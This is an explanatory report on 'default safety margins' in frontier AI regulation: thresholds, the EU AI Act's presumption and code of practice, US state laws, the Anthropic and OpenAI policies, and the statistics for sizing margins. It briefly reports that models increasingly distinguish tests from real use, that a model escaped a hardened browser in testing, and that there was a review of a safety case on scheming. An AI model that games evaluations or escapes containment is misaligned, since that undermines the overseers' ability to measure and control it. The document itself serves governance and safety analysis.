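# Default safety margins that AI developers can reduce with evidence

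## What is a default margin that evidence can shrink?

In AI regulation, a default safety margin is extra caution that a developer must apply to a new model until it can show that less is enough. Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new large language model, but the model could guide someone with no laboratory training through making a biological weapon. The company has tested the model on a few hundred written virology questions, and two biologists have spent a week probing it. The results are mixed, and nobody knows how scores on such tests translate into success in a laboratory. Better tests would take months. In the meantime, a regulator has to assume either that the model is about as dangerous as the weak tests suggest or that it is considerably more dangerous.

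The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Waiting may not produce that data, since models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable.

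With a default margin, the regulator starts from a pessimistic assumption and fixes in advance how pessimistic it is. The developer can then reduce the margin by supplying evidence of a specified kind and quality, though there may be a minimum that no evidence can lower. No single author devised this scheme, and its parts are spread across laws, company policies and academic papers.

### Safety cases and fixed thresholds

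A developer can naturally present its evidence in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before then, firms in those industries typically demonstrated safety by following design rules, and critics complained that this gave firms little reason to assess the safety of the whole system.

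A safety case has an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for an AI model. The objective is to keep the model's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence is test results and reports from outsiders hired to try to make the model misbehave. The scope is release to anyone with a free online account, until the model improves by more than a stated amount. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

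Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. They also acknowledge that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available at the time. A safety case also normally leads to a yes-or-no decision, and a default margin would add a rule for the wide range of cases in between, where the argument is decent but thin.

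Governments and companies have so far relied mostly on fixed thresholds, which are preset levels at which duties begin. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts these thresholds by what they measure.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Compute is easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

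A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. In biology, OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as a better proxy for danger than compute and would make it the main trigger for extra safeguards. Capability is still a proxy, because harm also depends on how many malicious people use the model and how well prepared society is.

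A risk threshold directly limits how likely a given harm may be. US aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In principle this is what a regulator wants, but estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that in 2024 Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly express acceptable risk as capability thresholds, often neglecting the threat landscape. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes to start from expected harm instead, but for biology its method lacks a key input, namely expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon.

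None of these thresholds depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose one developer's model scores just under a capability threshold after an afternoon of casual prompting, and another's gets the same score after six months of expert effort. A regulator applying only the threshold would impose the same duties on both developers, although the first score is much weaker evidence of what the model can do.

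### Four forms of margin

The most literal margin is a multiplier on estimated risk. If a developer's best estimate is that its model adds a one-in-a-million chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and the default multiplier is ten, the regulator treats the risk as one in 100,000. Making the limit ten times stricter has the same effect, and this is how Koessler and colleagues describe a "margin of safety": the more a regulator fears underestimating a risk, the lower it sets the threshold, especially where the harm is grave and irreversible. As an example of aversion to large accidents, they cite a Dutch nuclear rule that lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. A multiplier requires a numerical risk estimate, and if that estimate is a poor guess, the multiplied figure will be too.

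A regulator can avoid estimating risk by requiring models to stay some distance below a capability threshold. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend setting thresholds at "highly conservative levels" that can move in light of rigorous assessments and robust safeguards. This comes close to a margin that evidence can shrink. If the feared capability is human-expert skill with biological weapons, they suggest setting the threshold halfway to that level, especially for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them. The buffer in Buhl and colleagues' example safety case is measured partly in time, allowing for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and added software. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI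 also contains a safety margin.

Raman and colleagues also offer a statistical version, in which a developer compares the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) instead of with the average. Say the limit is 15 percentage points, and a trial finds that a model raises novices' success rate by 8 points, with an interval from 0 to 20. The average is within the limit, but the model fails because the upper end is above it. If a bigger trial found the same 8 points with an interval from 4 to 12, the model would pass. More data narrows the interval and so shrinks the margin, without anyone having to negotiate the reduction. But the interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the participants used the model clumsily, a bigger trial of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

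A third option, and the one with the clearest precedents, is to apply stronger safeguards than the measured capability requires. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 protections, which included software that blocks dangerous answers about weapons and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but explained in its report on the decision that the model did so much better than its predecessor on key tests that the company could not rule out the need. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if later testing put the model below the relevant threshold. OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the "High" definition in biology.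 Both companies set the margin themselves and, under their own policies, would also decide when to lift it.

Finally, a developer can delay release or limit access. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company released Fable 5, which is built on the same underlying model as its newer Mythos 5. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic called the settings "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Some legitimate scientific questions would also go to the weaker model, but the company expected this to happen less as testing continued.

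That overbreadth in Fable 5's safeguards is a margin in the strict sense, because it was caution beyond the best estimate and Anthropic expected to reduce it as it learned more. The earlier restriction on Mythos Preview is a less clear example, because Anthropic attributed it to a large increase in capabilities, which is a reason to restrict a model even when nobody doubts the test results.

### Uncertainty and danger

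Here, danger means how much harm a model could do, and uncertainty means how far off the estimate of that harm might be. A default margin covers only the uncertainty, and good testing shrinks the margin. The same testing can also raise the estimate of danger. The example below uses invented figures and a multiplier to show how danger and uncertainty combine.

| Stage | Best estimate of yearly risk | Multiplier | Risk the regulator assumes |
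|---|---|---|---|
| Before good tests | 2 in a million | 10 | 20 in a million |
| After good tests, model less dangerous than feared | 1 in a million | 3 | 3 in a million |
| After good tests, model more dangerous than feared | 15 in a million | 3 | 45 in a million |

In the last row, the developer has done everything right and earned a smaller multiplier, but it still faces more than twice the original requirement. A regulator therefore can't truthfully promise that testing will always reduce the requirement.

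A case like the one in the last row arose at OpenAI in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early tests of a coming model, Astra, could not rule out "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model can meet that definition by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. While it was still unsure whether Astra had this level of ability, OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new controls.

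In further tests, Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new test set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical definition.

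By September, the doubt about the threshold was gone, and the requirements that had been a precaution in August were an ordinary duty. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it planned to give a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions first.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

A default margin places the burden of uncertainty about a model's danger on the developer, who has heavier duties until the evidence improves. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) defends that allocation by pointing to other high-risk industries, where a firm must show that its activities keep risk below an acceptable level. Under its proposal, a regulator would name the risks and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to prove that it stays under them. The paper's illustrative limit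 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons is one in 100,000. The paper also cites a point the physicist Richard Feynman made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Earlier flights had survived damage that the designers neither expected nor fully understood, but this did not guarantee that the next flight would survive. Similarly, a clean record does not guarantee the future safety of AI models that nobody fully understands.

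Buhl and colleagues also argue that developers can find out what is safe more efficiently than a regulator can, because they know more about their models, know it earlier and employ much of the relevant expertise. This argument is persuasive for capabilities but weaker for risk as a whole. As Koessler and colleagues note, governments hold the intelligence about malicious actors and about where society is vulnerable. A company can show what its model can do in biology, but it has no good way to count the people who would try to use the model for an attack, so a regulator can't get a complete risk estimate from the company alone.

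One objection to putting the burden of proof on developers is that they may be unable to meet it. *Taking control* (2023) proposed prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of compute unless the developer gave affirmative evidence of safety, but acknowledged that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety. If no developer can meet the burden, the rule is a ban, which some people would welcome but which is a different policy from the one proposed. A reducible margin is milder because a developer that cannot prove its model safe may still go ahead with heavier safeguards or fewer users, and can loosen these restrictions somewhat with partial evidence.

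Other fields used default safety margins long before AI. Structural engineers design a beam to bear more than the load they expect, because materials and loads vary. Toxicologists traditionally set a safe dose for people by taking the highest dose that did animals no observable harm and dividing it by 100. That number combines a factor of ten in case humans are more sensitive than the animals with another factor of ten because some humans are more sensitive than others. Because each factor covers a particular uncertainty, a study that resolves the uncertainty can justify reducing that factor. US pesticide law adds another tenfold factor for children, which regulators may lower if they have reliable data. AI developers have no comparable experience to draw on, so a starting factor of ten or 100 for a language model would be largely a matter of judgment.

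Duties could begin at a fixed line, or developers could start with a large default margin that evidence can reduce. With a fixed line, the company with the week of biology tests would know beforehand which score triggers which duties, and a regulator could check compliance fairly easily. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders can scrutinize specific rules and officials can apply them consistently, but they warn that such rules give developers little incentive to develop safety practices beyond what the rules contain. A reducible margin would put the company under heavy duties from the start and let it reduce them with evidence. That would burden some harmless models and require a regulator able to tell good evidence from bad.

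## Where do such defaults already exist in AI law and company policy?

The EU has come closest to putting a reducible margin into law. Its AI Act contains a default that a developer can overturn with evidence, and a code of practice under the Act separately requires a safety margin. American state laws contain neither and mostly hold developers to their own policies. Some of those policies have contained concrete margins, including one numerical margin.

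### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, places a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" category if technical evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes, without requiring a test, that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities.

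This is a rebuttable presumption, a legal default that holds until the affected party shows that it should not apply. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out how to contest it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category.

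Suppose a company used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model that translates between hundreds of languages but is worse at science and programming than much smaller models. The company could argue that the compute had let the model cover more languages without giving it any dangerous ability. If the Commission agreed, the model would leave the category and the company would be free of all the extra duties. If the Commission found the argument decent but incomplete, all the duties would still apply, because a presumption can't be partly rebutted. A margin could be partly reduced on evidence like that.

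The provider may also have to make its case before it has a finished model. According to the Act's explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the computing power up front. They can therefore know months ahead that a model will exceed the threshold. But the best evidence about danger comes from testing the finished model, and at the notification stage a company may have only forecasts and results from smaller models.

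Article 52 allows reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider of such a model can ask for a new decision after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and must wait another six months if the Commission says no. The article doesn't explicitly let a provider try again after its arguments against the compute presumption have failed. Six months is also a long time in this industry. Anthropic began selling a model of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview to the public less than three months after restricting that model.

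The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter already had doubts about the compute threshold in July 2025. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter* on the Future of Life Institute's website, they said they had expected only 5 to 15 companies to face the systemic-risk duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, explore measures of capability, and set up a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for contesting the presumption, which suggests they did not expect Article 52 alone to be quick enough.

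### A safety margin without a number

The code of practice is voluntary, but a company can follow it to comply with the Act. For each major risk, such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model, a signatory must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The signatory then decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.1 requires it to include a safety margin in that decision.

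The margin has to allow for changes in the model, mistakes in the assessment and failures of the safeguards. For example, the two biologists who spent a week probing the company's model might have got less out of it than a patient attacker would, which the code calls under-elicitation. Someone might later build software that helps the model plan experiments it now gets wrong, and users might find a wording that gets past the filter on dangerous answers. The company should therefore treat the model as closer to the next tier than its scores indicate.

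Measure 4.1 also refers to the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a regulator could use to link a company's margin to its testing record. Suppose that within weeks of each of a company's last three releases, users discovered an ability that the company's tests had missed. The company would have a rough measure of its error and a reason to widen its margin. A company whose tests had been accurate could argue for a narrower one. Developers would in effect earn reductions over several releases, although this is not explicit in the code.

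In one case the code directly ties missing evidence to extra caution. Signatories normally have to bring in qualified outside evaluators. If a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without them. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must then account for the additional uncertainty from having no outside tests.

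The company decides how large the safety margin should be. On size, Measure 4.1 requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". The code sets no number or unit, and no schedule for reducing the margin as evidence improves. With identical test results, one company could stop a tenth of the way short of a tier and another halfway, and both could call their margins appropriate. A developer considering whether to pay for a six-month laboratory trial can't look up how much a good result would reduce its margin.

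The developer also makes the first decision about whether to proceed, and under Measure 4.2 it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model and adding safeguards, then reassess the risk. So a company can respond to a doubtful result with better evidence or stronger protections, and the code sets no general priority between the two.

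Before putting the model on the market, the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Measure 7.2 requires the report to give a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, including details of the safety margins. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This is useful because the company has to commit in advance to what would change its conclusion. Officials can compare margins across companies and question a thin one. The public may see much less, since a signatory has to publish only a summary, and only as far as managing the risks requires it.

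The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, so officials have had only a few months to work out what "appropriate" means in practice. They will need a lot of expertise, because each company can justify its margin in its own way. The drafters called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and recommended paying technical experts far more than governments usually do.

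### Lighter duties for models that resemble safe ones

The code comes closest to an earned reduction in Appendix 2.2, which covers "similarly safe or safer" models. For example, a company that has taken a large model through the full assessment can skip some of the work for a smaller, cheaper version if it can show that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

The old model must qualify as a "safe reference model", and the company must know enough about how it was built and what it can do. The company checks that the new model creates no materially different route to harm. It also runs lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of the specific dangerous ability, and the new model must score no higher than the old one, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. The company must know of no other difference that would make the new model materially riskier.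 It must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" in these comparisons for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

In return, the company does not have to hire outside evaluators for that risk, give independent researchers free access to study it, or publish a summary of its report. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do everything it skipped.

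This is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but it rewards a company for similarity to an older model, and the evidence about that older model may be poor. Any model that was on the market before the code was published can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The most advanced models mostly can't use this route, because a model that clearly beats its predecessors on the benchmarks does not qualify. Developers understand the abilities of these models least, and they get no comparable relief for producing better evidence about them.

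The code also exempts some models from its security commitment based on capability alone. A signatory need not meet the commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model.

### Published frameworks in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from the law firm Goodwin, lists its main duties. The most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. The governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

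SB 53 contains no presumption that a new model is dangerous. Its text, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it applies safeguards. The developer chooses the thresholds and can include a generous safety margin or none.

However, the developer must also implement and comply with the framework it publishes. If a company promises in its framework to stay a certain distance below a threshold, that voluntary margin becomes a legal duty. Careful companies can use this to make their promises credible, but it may tempt their lawyers to keep the promises vague, since a vague promise is harder to break. The developer can change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

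*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law as an answer to the evidence dilemma raised in the *International AI Safety Report*. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The evidence is meant to help the state write better policy later, but good evidence does not reduce an individual developer's duties. A company that runs a year of excellent tests has to publish the same kinds of documents as one that tests for a week.

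Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's version, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says it requires disclosures, detailed public documents on risk management, and incident reports. Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it closer to California's law. But developers will still have only 72 hours to disclose an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's Department of Financial Services will also have broad power to write rules under the act, so it could add more specific requirements.

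As of December 2026, no AI rule in force appears to have both a numerical default margin and a schedule for reducing it. The EU's code requires a margin but doesn't set its size or a schedule for reducing it. SB 53 doesn't require a margin.

### Anthropic's buffer and its "cannot rule out" rule

Since the laws leave so much to developers, the size of a margin depends mostly on company policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve. These policies describe how a company will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable, usually by linking capability thresholds to safeguards.

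Anthropic published the earliest of them, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and included a numerical margin. The company worried that a model might become dangerous between tests during training, so it committed to testing for dangerous abilities every time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation. Anthropic also aimed for a safety buffer of six times effective compute, so that its tests would give a warning while a model was still that far below the level the company considered dangerous.

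The buffer had to be larger than the testing interval so that Anthropic could stop in time. A model might be just below the alarm level in one round of tests and have four times the effective compute by the next. The tests would then raise the alarm, but the level of real concern is six times the alarm level, so the model would still be short of it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic had tested only at every tenfold increase, the model could have passed both levels between rounds.

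If a model set off the alarm before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would by default pause training and deployment until they were. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and its board had to approve changes to the policy. The policy dealt with uncertainty mainly by gathering more evidence through frequent testing, but it had no schedule for shrinking the buffer from six to, say, three as tests improved. The buffer also depended on dangerous abilities growing fairly smoothly with compute. It would offer less protection than it seemed to if an ability appeared suddenly or the tests missed it.

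By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the problem had shifted from when to run the tests to how to interpret them. Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 protections unless it could rule out that a model needed them. The chief executive and the company's responsible scaling officer made the final decision. Anthropic released the model with more safeguards rather than delay it to look for evidence that it was safely below the threshold.

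Anthropic's safeguards came in levels, so Opus 4 would get either the ASL-2 protections of earlier models or the full ASL-3 set. If another month of testing had halved the uncertainty without removing it, the required level would have stayed the same. A company with levels like these can lower its margin only when the evidence justifies dropping a whole level.

### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

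In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent "High" in biology as a precaution and applied the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. Like Anthropic, OpenAI responded to inconclusive tests by adding protection. Stronger evidence about what novices could do with the model might have changed the rating.

Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. Fortune (2025) describes a four-person board-level panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of a new system it finds unsafe. The panel gives people outside the product team a say, but it is part of OpenAI, and no regulator had to approve the rating or would have to approve its removal.

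In December 2025 OpenAI went a step further with cybersecurity. According to Coulton's brief Bloomberg report, *OpenAI* (2025), the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk and was adding layers of safeguards accordingly. ChatGPT agent had received its rating after inconclusive tests, whereas OpenAI was now making the pessimistic assumption about unfinished models. This is much closer to a true default, although the company had chosen the assumption and could drop it.

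In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach, which includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Regulators don't enforce safety margins that exist only in such practices.

### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral commitments to pause from its policy. The 2023 version required it to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. The new policy puts more weight on public risk reports, one of which METR has since reviewed.

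A default has force only if missing evidence has a consequence, and in the 2023 policy the consequence was a pause. Under the new policy, missing evidence still leads to disclosure and possibly to more safeguards, but Anthropic's leaders have more freedom to decide to go ahead. Better evidence can still change their decision, but they no longer have to stop without it. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force against voluntary margins but much less against legal ones, because a regulator can impose the same margin on every developer in its market at once, though not on developers abroad.

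### Safety cases before training

Most of these defaults concern the release of a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI began to apply similar caution to training itself, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, and the early warnings about Astra's cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In the meantime, it would train and test at a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as intended and respond to human oversight.

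OpenAI required both more safeguards and more evidence. It tightened security for work on Astra and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. This is one of the few public figures on what a precautionary default costs a developer. But OpenAI did not specify how much evidence of alignment would be enough to restart the largest run, so outsiders could not predict when it would restart or check whether the company had met its own standard.

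The monitoring rules also contained a small default. If the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams, who had 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity, even without proof of a breach.

On September 28, OpenAI extended this reasoning to whole training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so by default the run does not go ahead. Ideally, the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI called these an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability.

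Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's operating rules. The documentation must cover how the training team trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. OpenAI could use the gap between this estimate and the training team's as a rough measure of uncertainty, and ask for more caution when the gap is wide.

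Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result. Each of them can veto the run, which makes the procedure stricter than approval by a single executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors must get enough access to check them. However, the reviewers are judging their own company's project. The leader of a training run is also accountable for its safety case in performance reviews, which could encourage honesty or just a more persuasive document.

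The guidelines, which OpenAI was still implementing in September, also cover evidence that goes out of date. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a security hole or another problem that could invalidate a safety case, staff must immediately activate a plan to pause all related runs, including those reviewers have already approved.

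## How large should the margin be, and how much should a result reduce it?

Anthropic's first policy had a buffer of six, and the EU's code of practice asks only for a margin that is "appropriate". A regulator that wanted to calculate the number could start from this rule:

best estimate of the risk × margin ≤ tolerated risk

Suppose the regulator tolerates a yearly chance of 10 in a million that a model leads to a mass-casualty biological attack. Wasil and colleagues' proposal uses a limit of the same size as an illustration. If the developer's best estimate is 2.5 in a million, the model passes with any margin up to four. With a margin of ten, the regulator treats the risk as 25 in a million, and the model fails.

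### Deriving the margin from the uncertainty

The margin should depend on how wrong the estimate could be. Experts are usually unsure about rare risks by a factor rather than a fixed amount. For example, they might put a risk at one in a million, give or take a factor of ten. Statisticians describe this kind of uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a NASA paper (Britton, Al Hassan and Ring), says this distribution suits failure rates because it never goes below zero and has a long upper tail.

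In a lognormal distribution of the true risk, σ is the standard deviation of the risk's natural logarithm. The true risk has a 5% chance of being more than e<sup>1.645σ</sup> times the median, so a regulator that wants to be 95% sure of staying within the limit should use that factor as the margin. If σ is 1.4, the margin is 10. If new evidence halves σ to 0.7, the margin falls to the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

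The size of the margin also depends on whether the developer's "best estimate" is a median or a mean. Britton and colleagues take a component with a reported rate of 50 failures per million hours and an upper bound nine times the median. If 50 is the median, the upper bound is 450. If 50 is the mean, which the distribution's long tail pulls above the median, the median is about 20 and the upper bound is 184. They recommend treating a reported figure as the median. A regulator would have to write this into the rule, because otherwise a developer could call the same figure a mean and need a margin of less than four instead of nine.

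Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. When analysts ask them for the 5th and 95th percentiles, their answers are often closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. Suppose a panel puts the 95th percentile at three times the median, but that value is really the 75th percentile. The true 95th percentile is then almost 15 times the median, and a margin of three would be far too small.

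### Upper bound or expected harm

A regulator could instead use the average of all the values the risk might take, which is the right figure for calculating expected harm. In a lognormal distribution, the average is e<sup>σ²/2</sup> times the median, so the margins are much smaller.

| Rule | Margin when σ is 1.4 | Margin when σ is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | 10 | 3.2 |
| Expected harm | 2.7 | 1.3 |

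The model with a best estimate of 2.5 in a million would immediately pass the expected-harm rule, at just under 7 in a million. It would pass the upper-bound rule only after the developer had halved the spread. Halving the spread would cut the margin by a factor of about three under the upper-bound rule, compared with about two under the expected-harm rule.

Expected harm is the right basis for a regulator who thinks that overestimating a risk is as bad as underestimating it by the same amount. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a report on how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses risk, argues that the public considers underestimating worse. It compares the agency to a traveler who would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late, and who therefore allows time for a long line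 at the ticket counter even though there may be no line. The report's committee did not endorse this position by consensus, and another appendix argued for the opposing view.

For AI misuse, the harms from too much and too little caution seem at least as unequal, since a needless delay would lose some months of revenue and useful work, while an underestimated risk could end in mass deaths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for bounding worst-case outcomes because good average performance can hide rare but severe failures, and because some of the danger comes from adversaries looking for weak points.

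But a 95% bound does not reflect how high the risk could be in the remaining 5% of cases. Imagine a model that probably poses a risk of 1 in a million but has a 4% chance of posing a risk of 100 in a million. The 95% bound is 1 in a million, while the average is about 5 in a million. Even with a lognormal distribution, the average exceeds the 95% bound when that bound is more than about 220 times the median. A regulator worried about catastrophes could calculate both the bound and the average and use the larger.

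### How far one result should move belief

To decide how much a test result should count, a regulator needs its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. The model then passes a test that safe models are ten times as likely to pass as dangerous ones. The odds become 1 to 40, and the chance of danger falls to about 2.4%. If the regulator had started at 50%, the same pass would have lowered the chance to about 9%.

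A tenfold result doesn't usually reduce the risk tenfold. If the model poses a risk of 1 in a million when safe and 100 in a million when dangerous, the test lowers the average risk from about 21 to 3.4 in a million, a factor of six, because even a safe model poses some risk. The 95% upper bound drops from 100 to 1 in a million because the chance that the model is dangerous falls below 5%. Since the bound can drop this suddenly, a single minor test could remove nearly all of the caution, which is a reason to reduce the margin in steps.

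Reviewers have found it hard to weigh evidence this way. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Two of them tried to judge how strongly the test results supported the argument's claims. They thought the exercise made them examine the evidence more carefully, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

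### What a clean benchmark can prove

The calculation is much easier for a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates what she calls the evidential ceiling, the most that a single result can change belief on a given testing budget.

She compares a dangerous model with an acceptable one that gives harmful answers half as often. If the dangerous model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, its chance of answering any one prompt harmlessly is 99%, compared with 99.5% for the acceptable model. The likelihood ratio after n harmless answers in a row is (0.99/0.995)<sup>n</sup>. Shifting the odds toward safety by a factor of two takes 138 such answers, and shifting them by a factor of ten takes 458. As harmful answers become rarer, the number of prompts needed grows in proportion.

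| How often the dangerous model gives a harmful answer | Clean prompts for a factor of 2 | For a factor of 10 | For a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

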